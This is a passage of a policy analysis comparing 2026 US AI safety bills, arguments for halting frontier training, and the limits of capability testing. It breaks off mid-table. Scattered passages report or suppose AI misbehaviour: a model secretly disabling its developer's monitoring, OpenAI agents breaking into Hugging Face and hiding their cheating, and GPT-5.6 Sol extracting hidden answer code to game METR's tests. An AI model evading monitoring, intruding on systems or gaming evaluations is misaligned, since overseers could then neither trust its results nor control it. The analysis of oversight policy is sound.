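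In June, the AI developer Anthropic published a framework that called for independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous releases. By October it was showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. OpenAI, another developer, called in September for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and "alignment-evaluation gates" before release. These gates would test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists these requests but does not explain who would decide whether a model had passed.

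Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask them for proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty can adapt to new risks without new legislation, but a company may not know in advance what counts as reasonable. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

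The table compares the four proposals with the most detail on testing and blocking.

| Proposal | Who examines | What triggers coverage | Length of review | Who may block, and on what finding | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | More than 10^26 FLOP | No deadline | Nobody on the basis of test results; release is illegal if the developer has not taken part | None specified |
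| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers, hired by the developer | More than 10^26 FLOP; verifiers only for the largest companies | Continuing, with a report at least every six months | Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing in the department, then federal court in Washington |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | "Covered" models, under Commerce rules; applies again after substantial changes | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | None reported |
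| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom developers may pay | Frontier models | Periodic | Federal judge, at Commerce's request, on finding an imminent risk of major harm | A judge decides before any suspension |

### Differences that matter

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory but would not require models to pass. The Department of Energy would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could then release the model whatever the report contained. The bill leaves the question of blocking releases for later. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licences. The department would also have to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

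However, a developer must "participate in the program" before it can release anything, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. If the department decided that participating meant waiting for its report, it could hold up a release indefinitely. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory oversight, but calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and penalties a "de facto regulatory scheme".

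Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would examine the company more than the model, assessing its safety framework, management, monitoring of risks and response to the risks it found. Some independent testing seems likely, because developers would have to describe how they use a third party to check for dangerous capabilities, and verifiers would propose their own benchmarks when applying for a licence. But the Act would not require a government tester to examine each model before release. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill does propose compulsory testing by the state.

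Verifiers would accept a developer's safety measures if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the likelihood and the size of a disaster. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $50 million, and a popular model could easily bring larger benefits. If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected loss is $5 billion, and the benefits might not outweigh it. The result depends on a probability that present tests can't measure with any precision.

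The Secretary's emergency power uses a different standard. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain harmful acts without human oversight, or evading control. A catastrophic risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". This could mean that the disaster must be close, or only that the risk already exists. On the second reading, the Secretary could suspend a model as soon as it could help terrorists, even if none had tried to use it. Courts would probably have to decide which reading is right.

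Anthropic's October draft uses the same figures for deaths and damage and requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. The company's June framework listed four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Under the October draft, as Politico described it, the government could block a model only over the first three.

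The proposals also differ in whether officials can restrict a model before its release. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to restrict development and internal use as well as release. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by retraining and renaming the model. The Hawley-Blumenthal ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access, although the developer must take part in testing once it takes steps to begin training.

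Both the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also leave out a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it was. Commerce could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not lower it, though it would need to lower it if developers keep needing less compute for the same capability. Anthropic's June framework starts at 10^25 FLOP, so it would cover the 5 × 10^25 FLOP model if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on research.

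### One model under three bills

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to release it in six weeks. Over the past three years, the company has earned $3 billion and spent $8 billion on AI. In the company's own tests with the safeguards off, the model completes a simulated attack on a water utility in 2 of 10 attempts. The company's filters stop most such requests, and its engineers have already used the model internally for a month.

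Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company gives the Energy Department what it asks for. Government testers confirm the result, perhaps find a way around the filters, and describe both in a formal report. The company can still release the model on schedule and unchanged, unless the department insists that taking part includes waiting for the report, in which case the launch has no definite date.

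The FRONTIER Act would require the company to follow its own safety framework and publish its test results by the day of release, with sensitive details removed. The company is too small to need a licensed verifier. Commerce might learn of the water-utility result earlier, because the company would normally have to send it a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The launch would go ahead unless the Secretary then suspended the model, which would require deciding that two successes in a simulation, with the filters off, amount to an imminent catastrophic risk.

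If the same company had earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion, a verifier would already have access to its records and staff. If the verifier judged that inadequate safety measures posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but the government is more likely to be warned about it if the company is richer.

If the model is covered, it would go to the NSA for review under the American AI Security Act. If the review starts immediately and takes 30 days, the company can still meet its launch date. If the NSA uses the extension, the launch slips by 18 days. The agency might recommend stronger filters, which the company would generally have to install before release. But if the NSA does not finish in time, the company can release the model unchanged.

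The outcomes differ again if the model is poor at hacking but has secretly disabled the software its developer uses to monitor it. The NSA's review focuses on cyberattacks and weapons, so it could miss this. The Energy Department would look for it, because the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require testers to collect data on "scheming behavior". The FRONTIER Act would require the company to report the deception within 72 hours if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

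### Too few testers, and the cost of waiting

Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews. The government is also short of testers, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no new money for the Energy Department's programme.

By a rough calculation, the workload seems manageable. If eight developers each submitted one new model and four substantial updates a year, the NSA would have 40 reviews. It would be working on about three at a time if each took 30 days, or six or seven if each took 60. Expertise is a harder problem, because the NSA specializes mainly in communications and computer networks, while the bill also covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The agency could borrow specialists from other members of the TRAINS taskforce.

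If the NSA had too few testers, it would miss deadlines under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, and untested models would reach the public. Under the stricter reading of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a shortage of testers at the Energy Department would instead keep safe models off the market. Allowing release by default once a deadline passes gives officials a reason to work quickly, but the reviews would not accomplish much unless Congress funded them properly.

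The FRONTIER Act relies on private companies to supply the staff, which would take time. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier starting a year after the first suitable one gets its licence. If Commerce used all 180 days, that duty would begin at least a year and a half after the bill became law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers.

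Even a review that finishes on time makes customers wait for a better product, including hospitals and software makers that would use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. It also gives foreign competitors time to catch up. If the American lead in hacking ability is about four months, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggested, a 60-day review would halve the lead of American models on the market. The developer could keep improving its model during the review, though, and Trump's voluntary scheme already allows officials up to 30 days. Gottheimer replies, in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

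### Political misuse

As supporters of the voluntary approach warn, officials with the power to block models could use it against companies they dislike. But the government needed no such law in June, when its action against Anthropic kept the company's most advanced models suspended for nearly three weeks. A new law might make such action easier, or Congress might use it to control powers that officials already claim.

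The FRONTIER Act tries to do the latter. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an order made in any other way. But officials could cite a different reason, such as espionage, and a court would then have to decide whether that was their real reason.

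The procedure has several protections. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires written findings, lasts up to 90 days, and can be renewed only on fresh findings. The Secretary must publish final orders, with any sensitive details removed, and send every order to Congress within three days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

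The weakness is in the first 45 days, when no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. Anthropic's suspension in June and the 12-day delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 would both have fitted within that period. A Secretary who wanted to spoil a competitor's launch could issue a provisional order and let it lapse. The Secretary also appoints the department's AI security chief and can overrule that person.

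Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge before any suspension, and would bar other agencies from suspending models. This protects companies better, but if a model were already helping someone attack hospitals, even a few days in court could allow more attacks. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model alone for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The government could then still act almost as quickly, with most of the opportunity for abuse removed.

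### Paid evaluators and company-written rules

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers could pay the people who evaluate them. Anthropic's draft forbids tying payment to the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for annual auditors. This rule stops a company from paying for a good report, but an evaluator may still go easy on a client to keep next year's contract.

The FRONTIER Act adds stronger checks on verifiers. They must show their independence from the AI industry and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. Commerce can order an extra assessment whenever it needs to check their findings. It must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

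The bill also gives licensed verifiers immunity from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, few firms might accept work where one mistake could bankrupt them. But with this much immunity, a careless verifier would risk only its licence. Congress could weaken the financial tie between verifiers and developers by collecting fees from developers and having the Commerce Department assign the verifiers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to pay for their registration.

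A related worry is that the companies may propose rules that favor themselves. The Next Web argues that well-resourced developers already do everything OpenAI proposes, so the rules would cost OpenAI little and burden smaller competitors. It also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally backs a political group that campaigns against state AI rules, while the company supports several state bills in California.

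The argument about smaller companies has less force against the FRONTIER Act, which applies its verifier provisions only to companies with billions in revenue. Anthropic's draft can also be judged by comparing its clauses with the House bill's, rather than dismissed because Anthropic wrote it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

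### Whether federal law should replace state law

Congress can preempt state law, which means replacing it with federal law. Obernolte and Trahan first tried to do this in June with a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of any AI model, including everything a developer does before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

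The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors aimed the clause at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, all named in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

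The clause could leave a gap in regulation because the bill's own duties start at 10^26 FLOP, while its limit on state law protects anyone who builds an AI model. A state could not require risk reports from developers of slightly smaller models, and the federal government would not require them either.

Technology companies want a single national standard because they sell the same model in every state. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate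 covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use in judging the value of replacing a few frontier safety laws.

Opponents of federal preemption say that states act faster and can try different approaches. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was criticising a three-year limit in the June draft that the July bill omits. The July bill's permanent rule strengthens his point about time, although it would affect fewer laws. On the same panel, Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

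The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Only Congress could settle the matter with a clear statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

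On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Its new preemption clause would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, but would override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

A floor requires someone to decide which law is more protective, and that can be difficult. Fiefia's bill in Utah, which failed in 2026 after the White House opposed it, would have given developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. But the Utah bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act does not include. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause. In a clause-by-clause comparison, Utah would lose its reporting deadline but keep the right to sue, and companies would still have to follow different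 rules in different states.

Anthropic's position on preemption depends on how strong the federal law is. In June, it wanted states to keep their powers unless Congress passed rules at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own framework. Its October draft would override certain state laws, including California's. The two positions are consistent only if the draft is as strong as the framework, and critics have a reason to doubt that because the draft lists fewer dangers.

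### Prospects in the next Congress

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee in November. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

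Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican help, but most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans there. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has said that existing powers are adequate, and he wants a "minimally burdensome national standard".

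The floor makes a compromise harder because preemption of state laws is the main thing supporters of regulation could offer the White House and the technology companies in return for audits and emergency powers. Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte. That would probably please Democrats who objected to preemption in the June draft, but the bill would lose its Republican lead sponsor. A narrower bill on NSA reviews might attract more Republicans, and Lawler already supports one.

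Congress is under some pressure to act. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But House Democrats have not yet agreed on who would write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

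## The case for stopping development before dangerous capabilities appear

Testers can examine a model only after a company has trained it. Some researchers and politicians think that is too late for the most dangerous capabilities, because thieves might copy the model, or it might help its developer build something worse, before officials could respond. They want governments to limit which models companies may train.

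Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, sets out the reasoning in *The Closing Window*. He asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI could still do so, and what might prevent them. He does not call for an immediate halt.

He is concerned with "catastrophically dangerous" models, which include any model that could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automated AI research would therefore count even if it contained no information about weapons.

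### How governments could lose the power to act

Training is the easiest stage to control because it needs far more chips than running a finished model. It also leaves many copies of the model, since developers spread it across machines and save versions as they go. Even a company that deleted every copy couldn't prove to a rival government that it had done so. Barnett concludes that limits should apply to training.

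In the scheme Barnett describes, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing. They would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit less effective. Other countries could check all of this. People could keep using today's models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

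He identifies 15 developments that could defeat the scheme, in four groups:

| What governments would need to do | What could stop them | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find AI chips and monitor their use | Smuggling and stockpiling, chip factories in more countries, ways to fool the monitoring | Difficult, except for fooled monitoring |
| Catch dangerous training runs by their size | More efficient training, new methods, training split across small clusters, failed limits on research | Almost impossible for efficiency and new methods, difficult for the rest |
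| Keep dangerous models from running | A company trains one, its weights leak, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Keep political support at home and abroad | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement, war or new rival powers | Difficult for dependence and changes in world politics, possible for the rest |

Some of these problems make others worse. As training becomes more efficient, smaller clusters can train dangerous models, so inspectors have to visit more sites and governments have more reason to refuse inspections. Barnett thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably be impossible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

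He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return. Researchers do not know how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a company trains a model, they do not know what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to prepare early, and argues that this would cost relatively little.

A simple calculation, which is not Barnett's, shows what his argument depends on:

value of preparing now = q × s × B − c

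Preparing now to restrain AI is worthwhile if q × s × B is greater than c, where q is the chance that governments will later want to restrain AI, s is the chance that preparing now saves an option they would otherwise lose, B is the benefit of using that option, and c is the cost of preparing. If q is 10 per cent, s is 50 per cent and preparation costs $10 billion, the benefit must exceed $200 billion. A large catastrophe could easily cost more than that. But if s is only 1 per cent, because restraint would probably fail anyway, the benefit must exceed $10 trillion. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. Someone could reasonably support the preparations while doubting that governments will ever need a halt.

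Barnett wants governments to find existing stocks of chips and require new ones to report their location. He also wants them to limit direct purchases by small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. These limits would make chips easier to track but leave smaller firms and universities more dependent on a few cloud companies. He also recommends export controls on chip-making equipment, research into monitoring, and exchanges with China about data centres and the abilities of each side's models.

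Barnett treats mandatory reporting as the minimum for keeping track of capabilities. Developers would have to report what their models can do, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Moran's reporting bill covers capabilities and incidents but does not list hardware. Barnett's further options include outside audits, staff interviews and inspectors stationed permanently at each company, an idea he takes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

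### Why MIRI's governance team welcomes compulsory testing

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the MIRI governance team's blog that gives the author's own views, calls the bill "a great first step". The bill would give officials detailed information about advanced models, along with staff who could judge them. It would also set a precedent for imposing costs on developers, and the author thinks domestic institutions would make the United States more credible in talks with other countries.

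The post nevertheless concludes that the bill would not prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its author wants developers to disclose their plans before training a model or using it internally, because a superintelligent model could be dangerous before release. The bill already requires developers to take part before training begins. The author also wants the Energy Department's plan for permanent oversight to cover development abroad.

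### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to limit AI development now. Sanders introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is operating.

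The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. An early summary, Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which might have covered existing chatbots. The version reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Officials would still have to decide which domains count and how to measure performance in them.

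According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the new department's secretary would adjust each year. GPT-4 was probably above that threshold in 2023.

During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The ban on modification, read literally, could stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so a president who opposed the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

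Afterwards, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced model and get approval before deploying it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

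### Narrower bans on self-improving AI

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill and has also planned his own Human Control Over AI Act. His bill focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the bill would ban such models, along with any that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

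The agency would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. Khanna consulted MIRI and other safety groups on the plan. Crowell & Moring describe Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's plan as building on the Sanders-Casar proposal. El-Sayed's plan would also ban recursive self-improvement and create an independent safety agency.

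Lawmakers would have to define self-improvement carefully. In September, Khanna said that AI able to train itself did not yet exist, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned that AI was already rapidly improving itself. Both could be right if models already do much of the research while people still direct it. A ban on improvement without human involvement would not cover that work, and a company might avoid the ban by having an engineer approve each step.

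### Calls to slow down, and Trump's refusal

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He warned that within a year, an incident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face could end with AI "taking over the entire internet". OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk joined his call the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

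Slowing development is a weaker demand than a ban. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Amodei's plan included opening Anthropic's systems to outside evaluators, but Khanna said it fell well short because it did not ban self-improving AI. Earlier that year, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both supported slowing or pausing development if other countries did the same. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites both statements and a 2023 appeal by more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists for a pause of at least six months.

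Some employees of AI companies want stricter limits than their chief executives do. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, as did Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Scholz said the most likely result of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It is unclear from these endorsements how many of their colleagues agree.

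President Trump has refused to stop development. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he seemed to be using the word for AI in general. A week later he said that AI companies would be "policing each other", Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reported. The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee in November. Even in the new Congress, Democrats will probably face an "uphill battle" over AI rules, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

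### If other countries continue

Trump describes AI as a race with China, and the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, warns that hasty rules could make the US lose it. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that China would probably ignore a ban, leaving Americans with weaker defences against Chinese models.

The risk depends on how long a pause lasts. CAISI's assessments in 2026 put leading Chinese models about four to eight months behind American ones. Congress could hardly create and staff a cabinet department in that time, so the pause might use up the whole American lead.

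Khanna replies that China does not want to lose control of AI either, and that the two countries could agree on a ban with verification. Barnett also thinks an agreement is possible while the United States and China lead both AI and world politics, since each could bring in its allies. But the Sanders-Casar pause would not wait for an agreement. In December, Khanna said that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" and called losing the race to China "an economic and national security nightmare", according to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

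People who favour a pause disagree with their critics about the main source of danger. If it is a rival having the better model, an American pause increases the danger. If a superintelligent model would escape anyone's control, as MIRI fears, building it first would not protect the United States. Even then, an American pause would help only if it delayed such a model worldwide or made an agreement more likely. This is a reason to make a long pause conditional on China's participation, as Hassabis and Amodei suggested.

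### Whether anyone could check

Barnett acknowledges that an agreement would require intrusive inspections. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes inspection easier, but governments may refuse to let inspectors into military ones.

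Inspectors would also need to tell whether chips were training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. The tools for this are still at an early stage and would have to withstand governments' attempts to defeat them. As a last resort, countries could disconnect their chips and let rivals verify this, though they would then lose the use of existing models too.

Limits on research would be harder to verify, though inspectors could interview researchers regularly. So few people can advance the frontier that a country would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

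### Ordinary models and the cost of delay

Raus also objects that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence and that a broad ban would stop ordinary improvement. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems. But according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring also list the ability to break into secured systems, but under superintelligence itself rather than its precursors.

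Models have already done some of these things. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also tried to hide their cheating. Supporters may welcome a ban that covers such models, but it would affect current products as well as a future superintelligence. Congress could make the ban's scope clearer by applying it only to models that reach a measured level of ability, though developers and officials would still have to trust the tests.

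The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Blaze Media's *Bern notice* treats the dangers as serious but warns that a cabinet department could make political decisions about which systems may proceed.

A pause would also delay benefits. Casar himself hopes for medical breakthroughs, and Raus wants businesses to have the latest models to defend their networks. Barnett's scheme would reduce these losses by letting people use existing models and allowing some training for narrow, safe purposes, but it could not replace what a better general model would have offered. He expects restraint to cause greater losses over time, as people come to rely on AI and companies build data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

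## How far tests show what a model can do

Barnett objects that testing comes after the model exists. Tests may also miss what the model can do. This matters to every position, because officials act on test results whether developers share them voluntarily, developers are required to report them, or a government laboratory produces them.

A model that completes a simulated attack has the ability to do so under the conditions of the test, with those tools and that much computing time. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would catch the ability if it were there:

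chance that the model has the ability after a clean result = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance officials gave, before the test, that the model has the capability, and d is the chance that the test detects the capability when it is present. If p is 20 per cent and the test catches nine cases in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If the test catches only one case in five, a clean result lowers it only to about 17 per cent. Evaluators seldom know d for a dangerous capability, but several things are known to lower it.

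### Weak elicitation

CAISI (2026) acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thinks this is probably because of the instructions it gives the model, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the token limit. CAISI keeps these the same for every model, so the scores understate what a determined user could get from a model.

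The format of a test also affects its results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how multiple-choice questions and the software around a model affect measurements of its safety. The paper did not test knowledge of weapons or hacking, but it predicts from its results that multiple-choice tests would misstate the risks in those areas, and it calls testing this prediction its most urgent follow-up.

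Evaluators can check their set-up for mistakes by trying to reproduce a score the developer has published. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on graduate-level science questions. But a match on written questions doesn't prove that testers have set up a hacking agent properly, and Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 that CAISI could have tried to reproduce.

### Short or restricted access

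Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information from its developer and time to work.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and the model's written reasoning | Broad description of training topics, list of safeguards, statements about the company's own results | At least 20 business days | The model has the abilities found, and probably has no obvious weakness that testers missed |
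| AL2 | Adds retraining on the evaluator's own data and the probabilities behind each answer | Adds test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards resist targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal workings | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate available, and whether the developer's own reported results hold up |

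The probabilities in AL2 help evaluators detect abilities that appear rarely. If a model gives the correct one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with the probabilities can read that 1-in-1,000 chance directly.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and models that pose little risk. They suggest AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation, as it would under a power to block release. As of January 2026, they had found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements.

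Practice has fallen short even of AL1. The EU's code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, far more than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Longer testing causes delay, and it also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the released version may differ from the one tested.

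### Tests that are too easy

*FUSE* (2026) includes 75 public multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. All three models it tested scored above 98 per cent on them, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. A regulator who treated a high score on these questions as a sign of danger would have to restrict even this obsolete model.

Easy tests can also rank models in the wrong order. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97 per cent to 92 on one set of school mathematics problems, but lost by 44 per cent to 60 on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

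### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task it could complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

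METR normally marks a cheating attempt as a failure, and the table shows the results when it scored such attempts differently. The last column shows whether a hypothetical law restricting any model with a time horizon above 30 hours would apply.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Under a 30-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The developer may release the model |
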